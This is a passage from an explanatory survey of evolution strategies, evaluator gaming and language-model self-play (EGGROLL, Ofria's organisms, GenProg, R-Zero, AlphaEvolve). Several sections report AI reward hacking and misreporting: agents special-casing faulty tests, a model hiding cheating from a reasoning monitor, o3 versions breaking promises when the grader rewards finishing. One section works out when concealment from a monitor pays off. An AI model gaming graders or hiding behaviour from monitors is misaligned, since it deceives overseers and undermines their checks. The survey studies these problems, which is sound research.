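This protects only against fragile tricks. A model that always answers that a puzzle has no solution would probably keep doing so after a little noise is added, so its copies would also get the undeserved marks. The evidence is also limited to one model and one task, with four runs per setting. Evolution strategies did not need a penalty that GRPO needed in this test, but this does not establish that they game rewards less in general.

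### Cheaper tests with less information

A round of evolution strategies with 30 copies of a model produces 30 scores, so its update can only combine 30 random directions in a space with billions of dimensions. A backward pass, by contrast, gives a slope for every weight. Evolution strategies partly make up for this by skipping the backward pass, which saves memory and, by Salimans and colleagues' estimate, about two-thirds of the computation per attempt.

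But giving every copy its own full set of random noise is slow on graphics processors (GPUs), which work best when many calculations share the same weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a method called EGGROLL. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, ordinary noise requires about 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL can instead draw one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each and multiply them to produce noise for the whole table. The GPU then does the main calculation with the shared weights and adds a small correction for each copy. For large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster.

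Each copy's noise is now very restricted, but the sum over many copies is not. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that at a width of 4,096 the restriction adds only 0.098% to the random error, assuming the score changes roughly linearly near the current weights. They also tested unpaired copies in place of EGGROLL's pairs with opposite noise. Unpaired copies did better in 11 of 14 tests with equal running time, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and were never significantly worse. Ba and colleagues explain that pairing helps less with language models because the two copies' answers can diverge after the first few words, so their errors no longer cancel.

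Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL, an evolution strategy, with GRPO, a gradient method, on the same hardware for the same length of time. A 1.5B RWKV-7 model reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. One GPU could generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL, but only 64 with GRPO. RWKV-7's recurrent design leaves more memory for large populations. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally. EGGROLL also raised a 14B RWKV-7 model from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, in 12 hours on 32 GPUs. GRPO needed too much memory to run in that setup.

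Evolution strategies need far more copies of a model to train it from scratch than to fine-tune it. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model with integer weights, using populations from 2 to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the model's error in predicting text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size. A population of 2 did much worse. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the gradient-trained transformer. The extra computation might be acceptable when data is scarce and computation is plentiful, or when a model has no usable gradient.

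## Digital organisms that played dead during tests

Researchers who train networks with evolution strategies select for a score they want to raise. Charles Ofria, of Michigan State University, instead used selection to stop a trait from improving. He tested self-copying programs and deleted any that had become faster at copying themselves. Lehman and colleagues report that programs evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and resume afterwards.

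### Ofria's test and its two repairs

Ofria's digital organisms were small programs that replicated in a computer's memory, sometimes with mutations. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and therefore replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study a different advantage, robustness to harmful mutations, in populations with high mutation rates. Gains in speed would have obscured the effects of robustness, so he tried to block them.

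1. Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused and put the mutant in a separate test environment.
2. It measured how fast the mutant replicated there.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. He found that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no gain in speed and they passed. In the main environment, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

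Ofria first tried drawing the test's inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment, so that organisms could not detect the test from its inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms that now passed the test performed the tasks that sped up replication only at random times.

A simplified calculation shows why it helps to perform a task only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs a beneficial task with probability p, and the test deletes it if it does so while being measured. It survives with probability 1 − p and then benefits from the task a fraction p of the time, so its expected gain is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0 for an organism that always performs the task, 0.09 for one that does so 90% of the time, and 0.25, the maximum, for one that does so half the time. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so exact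 copies of a survivor were not tested.

The second repair worked. Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestor. An organism could no longer gain by behaving differently in a separate test, because deletion now depended on how fast its lineage actually replicated.

### Program repair and poisonous mushrooms

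GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. The user writes a set of tests, and a candidate repair's fitness is the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues report three times when GenProg scored well without repairing anything. They also describe an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat.

| Task | What the evaluator measured | What the researchers wanted | What evolved |
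|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A sorted version of the input | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Repair a program with a known correct output | The difference between its output and a target file | The correct output | A program that deleted the target files |
| Repair a program within a limit on computation | Processor time | A program that does its work and stops | Programs that slept forever |
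| Learn which objects are food | Rewards for eating food and avoiding poison | Learning to recognise each object | Networks that alternated between eating and not eating |

After one program deleted the target files, the test gave every candidate a perfect score, including those that were still broken. Selection could therefore no longer favour good repairs over bad ones.

In the food experiment, the researchers changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that evolution could not build the answer into a network. But they always alternated food and poison. Networks evolved with almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input, because they only had to reverse their response after every reward or punishment. Randomising the order solved the problem.

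### Why no intention is needed

Selection acts on what a candidate does while the evaluator is measuring it. If the test differs from ordinary use, a variant that responds to the difference can do well in both. Mutations happened to make some of Ofria's organisms stop on particular inputs, and the system deleted faster organisms that lacked this response. The survivors could evade the test without having a concept of it or a plan to do so.

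In GenProg, only the test score affected whether candidates reproduced, so they benefited less from behaving differently in use. Returning an empty list was easier to find than a correct repair. Ofria's organisms, however, also produced more descendants by replicating faster outside the test. His test selected against faster replication but left this strong advantage in place, so variants spread if they could pass the test and still replicate faster outside it.

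In these cases the evaluator failed, whereas with a deceptive objective the right solution scores best but the search has trouble reaching it. Breeding more candidates would only have given GenProg more chances to find the empty-list solution.

### Gradient training with a flawed grader

Models trained with gradient methods also game their evaluators. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, models trained with the gradient method GRPO sometimes learned to produce meaningless symbols of the right length. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares Ofria's organisms with an experiment by Baker and colleagues on a language model that cheated at its tasks. During training, a second model read the first model's reasoning and penalised any cheating it found. After prolonged training, the first model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

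Hochberg argues that reinforcement learning has the ingredients of selection. A model tries different behaviours, they earn different rewards, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely to persist. In simple mathematical models, the frequencies of behaviours follow the same equations as the frequencies of types in an evolving population.

This makes it possible to calculate when a penalty encourages concealment. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 point, and hiding it loses 0.1. Without a penalty, open cheating scores 1 and hidden cheating 0.9. Now suppose a monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, and cancels the reward for any cheating it catches. Open cheating then scores 0.1 on average and hidden cheating 0.6. In Hochberg's model, hiding becomes the better option whenever the reduction in the risk of detection exceeds the loss from hiding. Removing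 the reward for all cheating, for example by repairing the faulty test, gives concealment no such advantage.

Hochberg also describes the limits of the analogy. A model has no genes and does not reproduce, and its behaviours share the same weights, so training one can change another. Mutations arise independently of what selection rewards, while a gradient update changes the model in the direction that increases expected reward. In Ofria's experiment, a mutation had to make an organism stop on the test inputs before selection could preserve that behaviour. Gradient training can also preserve concealment that arises by chance, but it can push a model towards concealment as well.

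### Models that side with their grader

A model that does what its automated grader rewards may look the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader gives high scores to the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed about its grader.

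1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite style. The other authority might be users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the style of their code.

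The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy tends towards the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is siding with the grader. The documents had to describe more than the grader's preference because, in preliminary tests, models inferred that others wanted what the described authority wanted, so following the grader could have been an attempt to please users.

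Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. Behaviour changed much less over the run when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities.

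The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and it could finish its task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
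|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply less honest. Its behaviour had come to depend more on what it predicted the grader would reward, and in some transcripts its written reasoning described the conflict openly. Ofria's organisms could only react to particular inputs, but a language model may be able to work out what an unfamiliar test rewards.

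Models that others had trained to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the same method to compare versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find that the training increased sensitivity to the grader.

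### Why a trait spreads in training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a simpler mathematical model, in which enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

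Suppose a model can earn reward in each environment either with a trick that works only there or with a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Each trick starts with a weight of 1 and the general strategy with a weight of 0.001. Training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that would succeed in that round's environment.

| Environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of the general strategy |
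|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,049 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 1,049 |

The general strategy benefits from every round, while each trick benefits only from rounds in its own environment. This invented example exaggerates the speed of the change, because real training reinforces only what the model tries, and the model seldom tries a rare strategy.

Doing the task as the developers intended is also a general strategy. Whether training favours it over reward-seeking depends partly on how often the grader rewards something other than the intended behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting is one way to help training favour better motivations. The training instructions permit an exploit, so that a model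 can use it without learning to disobey.

A trait can also spread because it is linked to another one. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives a relation for the start of reinforcement learning that mirrors an equation Russell Lande developed for breeding and natural selection. In Lande's equation, the change in a trait depends on selection on all the traits and on how those traits vary together. On two sets of reasoning problems, the relation predicted that a model's answers would get longer, even though longer answers to the same question tended to earn less. Removing a reward for an unwanted trait may therefore not stop it from spreading.

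### Cheating by imitation

In these cases, a behaviour became more common either because selection copied the programs that had it or because training changed a model's weights. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied how cheating spreads among language-model agents whose weights stay fixed. Its 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

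Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

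In the main experiments, which used the model gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, which a program had labelled accepted or rejected depending on whether it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence that told the agents how acceptance worked. In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated if the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work.

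Further experiments changed one detail at a time.

- **Reversing the acceptance.** Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater.
- **Using an AI reviewer.** The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.
- **Warning the team.** When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent's warning in the team chat. When the record labelled it accepted, 82% did so after the same warning.
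- **Changing the model.** After seeing one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 agents cheated in 86% of cases instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra agents in 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

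An organism that evaded Ofria's test passed on the behaviour by reproduction, through the code its descendants inherited. Vaid's agents picked up cheating by imitation, from text they could read, so it could spread within a single round between agents that were not copies of each other.

A candidate that selection removes before it reproduces leaves no descendants, but a rejected cheat that stays in a shared record can still serve as an example. The designer therefore has to deal with the record as well as the cheater. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

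Imitation was also less lasting. When agents started a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. However, if developers later trained a model on the accepted work, the model could learn to cheat, and every copy would have the same weights. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting misbehaviour.

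These results show that testing one agent alone can greatly underestimate how often the same model cheats in a group. They don't establish how often cheating starts in ordinary teams of agents, because they apply to programming problems with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Competition among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks applied evolutionary reasoning to the wider competition to develop and use AI. In Hochberg's summary, Hendrycks predicts that competition among developers and among AI agents will favour agents with selfish traits. A trait is selfish in this sense if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system's motives.

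The argument relies on the usual conditions for natural selection. AI systems must differ, later systems must keep traits of earlier ones, and some traits must lead to more copies or wider use. Existing practice meets these conditions at least loosely, since companies build new models from older ones and choose which versions to release. Hochberg notes that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, before releasing Llama 4.

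To prevail, selfish traits must also bring an advantage that the people choosing between systems do not cancel. Suppose one agent completes 10 jobs a day and another completes 12 by skipping safety checks. If each agent's use grows every month in proportion to its output, the second agent's use grows by a fifth each month relative to the first's. Starting with 1% of the market, the second agent would have more than half after 26 months. If customers noticed the harm and rejected more than a sixth of its jobs, its share would shrink instead. Harm to people other than its customers would not slow its spread unless a law or a liability claim made someone pay for that harm.

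One objection is that AI development resembles breeding more than natural selection, because developers and customers choose which systems to copy. They can choose obedient ones, as farmers have bred docile animals, and the difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and the other models in Vaid's experiments suggests that they have variation to choose from. But Ofria also selected by a clear criterion, and for a time the population still changed in the direction he was trying to prevent. Breeding protects people only against traits they can detect in use and can reject without losing too much.

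Another objection, based on the limits Hochberg places on the analogy, is that models do not reproduce by themselves and developers can change a trait by retraining, without waiting for a better variant to appear. These differences weaken the inference from animals to AI, but commercial pressure still affects what developers choose to train. The argument also does not show that selfish systems always have the advantage. Cooperation can benefit systems that deal with each other repeatedly, and customers may pay more for a system they can trust.

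Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, regards some versions of the worry as more fundamental than others. The hardest version is that good values might be inherently disadvantaged against other value systems. A commercial advantage from skipping safety checks is an easier problem, because a rule binding every company could remove it. Such a rule would be harder to enforce if AI systems could copy themselves and obtain computing power without a developer's approval. The comparison with natural selection would then also be much closer, because nobody would be choosing which systems to copy.

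## Language models that set their own problems

In most cases of evaluator gaming so far, people designed the test. A language model can also train on problems it sets itself, sometimes supplying the answers too. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had one copy of a model write mathematics problems while another copy solved them, and trained each on the other's results. Over three rounds, the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1%, without any problems written by people. After a fourth round it fell to 46.5%.

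### One round of R-Zero

The writer and the solver start with the same weights and then train separately with GRPO, a gradient method, while selection applies only to the problems.

1. Freeze the solver and train the writer for five steps. The solver answers each new problem ten times, and the writer earns the most when half of the answers agree.
2. Freeze the writer and have it produce 8,000 problems.
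3. Let the solver answer each problem ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, which training then treats as correct.
4. Keep a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers match its label.
5. Train the solver on these problems for 15 steps. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.
6. Return to step 1 with the updated models.

The writer's reward for difficulty is

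r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. If p is 0.5, the reward is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. If p is 0.9, it is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Huang and colleagues base this on earlier theoretical work, in which the amount a solver can still learn from a problem is at least proportional to p(1 − p). The StarCraft league used the same formula to favour evenly matched opponents, but there the game itself decided who had won.

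The program also uses BLEU to group similarly worded problems within a batch, and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every problem in that group. If a quarter of the batch is nearly identical, each of those problems loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the 4B model's mathematics score after three rounds was 45.8% instead of 49.1%.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

The solver's most common answer can be wrong. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10, and the solver answers 12 five times, 10 three times and 8 twice. Then p is 0.5, so the writer gets the full reward and the problem passes the filter with the label 12. Training then rewards the solver for answering 12 and penalises it for answering 10.

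Agreement also doesn't show whether a problem makes sense. The expression 8 ÷ 2(2 + 2) equals 16 under one convention and 1 under another. If the solver's answers split evenly between the two, the writer again gets the full reward, though the solver has nothing to learn. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, note that disagreement can't distinguish hard problems from badly posed ones. A writer can therefore game its reward by writing confusing problems, which may be easier than writing hard ones.

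Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the labels on 200 problems from each round. By this check, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The problems were also getting harder, since the solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's problems right but only 47% of the third round's. As the problems become harder, the most common answer, which serves as the label, is less often right.

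### Early gains and later decline

The average scores on the mathematics tests, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the larger models took longer to decline. Some of the improvement did not depend on the two models adapting to each other. When Huang and colleagues trained the solver on problems from an untrained writer, the 4B model gained about a third as much as it did with the full method, and an 8B model gained about two-thirds as much.

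Wrong labels can't be the only explanation for the decline. In a second check, with Gemini as the judge, the 0.6B model began to get worse after a round in which 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were correct.

The size of the decline also depends on the set-up. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds, and the 4B model's score fell from 49.1% to 42.9%, almost back to where it had started. Dineen and colleagues also ran five rounds, but rewarded the solver for matching the writer's stated answer. Their 4B model, scored on a different set of tests, started at 30.1% and finished at 38.3%.

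Using separate models to write and solve the problems helps. When Huang and colleagues used one model for both, its score peaked at 47.3% after the first round and fell to 43.9% by the fourth. By the third round, only 33% of its labels were correct, compared with 49% for the two-model version. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

A larger population of models could check one another's answers, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Copies of one base model that train on the same problems are likely to be closer to the second case.

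### Absolute Zero and answers checked by running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a single model for both roles but get the correct answers by running code. The model writes a short Python program and an input for it. The system runs the program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise records the output. The solver then sees two of the three parts (program, input and output) and has to work out the third. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, for instance, the solver might have to predict the output for an input of 5, find an input that produces 11, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

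In Absolute Zero, the writer's reward for a problem is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. A problem that the solver gets right 10% of the time earns 0.9, and one that it gets right half the time earns 0.5. R-Zero would give the first problem a much lower reward, because it uses the solver's most common answer as the label, and that label is poor when hardly any of the answers agree. Absolute Zero can favour very hard problems because it gets the correct answer by running Python, even when the solver rarely finds it.

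Two 7B models trained this way on coding problems alone improved on mathematics tests by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points. Among models specialised in coding, overall gains grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3B to 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. Zhao and colleagues also report that a Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning during training, which a check of the final answer would not catch.

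Reliable answers do not guarantee a better score on every subject. Li and colleagues report that the 4B model scored 46.4% on the mathematics tests with Absolute Zero and 49.1% with R-Zero. But R-Zero had practised on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of checking the answers.

### Controlling which problems enter training

Running the code can reject bad problems before training and provide the correct answers for the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two uses and found that, for stable self-play, controlling the training data mattered more than grounding the reward in real answers.

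A 4B model was trained both to write Python programs (as the writer) and to predict their output (as the solver). A gate admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and printed the same output twice. The solver was rewarded either for predicting the real output or for agreement among its 16 answers. The writer received more reward when the solver failed, judged against either the real output or the output the writer had stated. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent; the starting accuracy was about 14%.

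| Writer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71 | 0.2 |
| Real output | Agreement | 67 | 0.2 |
| Stated output | Agreement | 67 | 0.7 |
| Stated output | Real output | – | 0.6 |

An agreement reward scores each answer by the share of the 16 attempts that gave it, whether or not it is right. An answer shared by 4 attempts earns 0.25, and one shared by all 16 earns 1. The easiest way for the solver to raise its reward is therefore to give the same answer every time. Without the gate, the solver's answers almost always agreed but were almost never correct within about 200 steps. Once every answer earns 1, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so the solver does not recover.

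Training with the real output as the reward failed for another reason. The writer produced programs whose output could change from one run to the next, for example because it depended on random ordering. The solver keeps failing to predict such programs, so in this system they earn the writer close to the full reward, even though the solver learns nothing from them.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small invented language, where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The model started at 53%, and all three gated versions reached 60% to 63%. Without the gate, the versions rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%, while those rewarded for the real output finished at 50% and 58%. The grounded reward therefore prevented collapse in this language but brought no clear improvement.

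The gate is itself an outside check because it runs every program, so these results don't show that filtering data makes outside checks unnecessary. R-Zero has no equivalent for problems written in words, because its filter relies on agreement among the solver's own answers.

Surprisingly, without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the writer's reward used real outputs than when it used the writer's own claims. Pu and colleagues explain that using real outputs leads the writer to produce cleaner problems, which make it easier for the solver to settle on one answer.

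They also tested a leaky gate, which let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. When it let through 5% of them, agreement and correctness had already begun to diverge on the training problems, but test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the gate let through 20%, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. A broader average that included other coding tasks still looked normal at the 40% setting, so someone who monitored only that average would have missed the collapse.

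With the strict gate, fewer than 1% of the writer's problems entered the data late in training, and the solver stopped improving. When Pu and colleagues loosened the gate after 150 steps to let through 5% of the bad programs, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% for the run that stayed strict.

### The same problem in different words

A valid problem can still add nothing if the solver has already practised the same method. Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's problem-writing model had produced three slightly reworded versions of one problem, which was to count the ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels side by side. Other problems differed only in their numbers, or set the same colouring puzzle in different invented towns. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it can treat such problems as different.

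The penalty also covers only the current batch. A writer can drop a type of problem in one round and return to it in the next without being penalised, much as the rock, paper, scissors agent returned to its old moves. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new problems with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% as R-Zero's training continued. These figures are high partly because GPT-4o was told to count any two problems that use the same technique as duplicates, but that does not explain the rise.

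Their repair, R-Diverse, gives the writer's reward a memory of past problems.

1. A coding model translates each problem into a short program that solves it, without names or story details.
2. A second model turns the program into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure how similar two solutions are.
3. The writer loses reward if a new problem is too similar to its closest predecessor, or too similar to past problems on average.
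4. The solver's training data includes 30% old problems, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

The limits are 0.5 for similarity to the closest predecessor and 0.25 for average similarity, and a problem loses half of any excess over each. A problem with a closest similarity of 0.8 and an average of 0.35 therefore loses 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. Novelty search used its archive in much the same way, but the writer here must also produce problems of the right difficulty.

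With R-Diverse, the 4B model improved in each of five rounds and reached 52.6%, while R-Zero fell to 42.9%. An 8B model rose from 49.2% to 56.5%, compared with 53.1% for R-Zero after five rounds. The share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory lowered the 4B model's final score by 3.0 points, and comparing problems by wording instead of by solution lowered it by 2.1. Translating problems into code suits mathematics, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for subjects that are hard to formalise.

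*OCNR* proposes a related fix in which a detector learns to recognise past problems and the writer receives extra reward for problems the detector does not recognise.

### Blocking part of the writer's vocabulary

Dineen and colleagues kept R-Zero's reward but restricted the tokens (words and word fragments) that the writer could use. Their method, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of tokens for each batch. Because the blocked tokens keep changing, the writer can't rely on one fixed template.

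In the ordinary R-Zero runs, almost all the narrowing in the writer's range of problems happened between the first and second rounds. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat, so they did not detect it. The table shows the solver's average percentage score on six mathematics tests after five rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary R-Zero | 15% blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
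| 8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

Blocking 25% of the tokens raised the 8B model's score by 4.4 points but lowered the 4B model's by 1.8. Dineen and colleagues think a larger model has more ways to express the same idea when some tokens are blocked. The method also lowered the score by 1.4 points when an 8B model wrote problems for a 4B model to solve.

The gain at 8B could have come from fewer wrong labels instead of more varied problems. To test this, the researchers took the last round's problems from each 8B run, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed (20% to 31% of them), and trained a new 4B model on each set. The model trained on problems from vocabulary dropout scored 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on ordinary R-Zero problems, so the problems themselves were better.

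### When new data teaches nothing new

Self-play can also continue to produce valid, differently worded problems after the solver has learned all it can from them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, look for this point by training a small language model on the text of one round and testing how well it predicts the next. Their measure is

gain = average prediction error on the new round − average prediction error on the old round

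If the errors are 2.3 and 2.0, the gain is 0.3, and the new round contains patterns missing from the old one. If both errors are 2.0, the gain is zero.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero on a 4B model for 15 rounds. The gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and a lasting decline began in round 9. Four more commonly used signals, including the variety of wording and the variation in reward, fluctuated without predicting the decline. They therefore stop training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. They also give more weight to examples that the small model finds hard to predict.

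The stopping rule is easier to justify than the weighting, because the measure can show that a round has brought nothing new but not that something new is worth learning. A problem may be hard to predict because it is new and useful, but a sudden run of nonsense would also be hard to predict.

### Losing rare cases

Huang and colleagues suspect that R-Zero's decline is partly a form of model collapse, in which rare cases gradually disappear as models train on text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues described this effect in *Nature* in 2024.

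Suppose a model learns from 100 texts, one of which describes a rare disease. It then writes 100 new texts, each with a 1% chance of describing the disease, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the new texts mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, neither the next model nor any later one will write about it. If at least one does, there is a similar risk of losing the subject in the next round. The chance that it has been lost after ten rounds is about 84%. A subject that appears in half of the original texts has almost no chance of being lost over the same ten rounds.

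Chance alone removes the disease, without anyone selecting against it. R-Zero adds selection. If the solver gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the first usually becomes the label, and training makes the second rarer even when it is correct.

Filtering can slow this loss or speed it up. A filter that favours typical texts, and so discards half of those about the disease, raises the chance of losing the disease in the first round from 37% to about 60%. A filter that checks facts keeps errors from building up, but it can't restore a subject that the model no longer writes about. R-Zero's filter, which removes problems with too much or too little agreement, helped over three rounds. Without it, the 4B model's mathematics score was 47.4% instead of 49.1%, and its average on general reasoning tests was 26.7% instead of 31.2%.

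Fresh data can bring a lost case back. If 10 of the 100 texts in each round come from the original source, a disease that has disappeared has about a 10% chance of returning in any round. If the original 100 texts stay in the training set, the disease can't disappear from the data.

Human data also improved R-Zero's results. Huang and colleagues trained models on human-labelled mathematics problems, either directly or after rounds of R-Zero. Using R-Zero first raised the best score by 2.4 points for the 4B model and 3.7 points for the 8B model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a version that shows the writer a few human examples and trains the solver on medium-difficulty problems from both the writer and humans. An 8B model trained this way scored 3.0 points higher in mathematics than one trained with R-Zero.

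## AlphaEvolve and the evolution of programs by language models

R-Zero had no dependable way to check its answers, so its solver could settle on a wrong one. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May, avoids this problem by taking on only tasks where a program can score every candidate. A language model edits a piece of code, the scoring program runs the new version, and a store of past versions supplies the starting points for further edits. The objective stays fixed, and AlphaEvolve uses selection to search for programs that meet it.

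### The loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a procedure with these steps.

1. The user writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude, but it has to run.
2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from the store, along with several other past programs as inspiration.
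3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model proposes edits. Each edit quotes a block of the parent's code and gives the block that should replace it.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program. It can begin with easy tests and drop the programs that fail them, which saves computation.
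6. It adds promising programs to the store with their scores, and returns to step 2.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve used the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate most of its proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to add occasional better ones.

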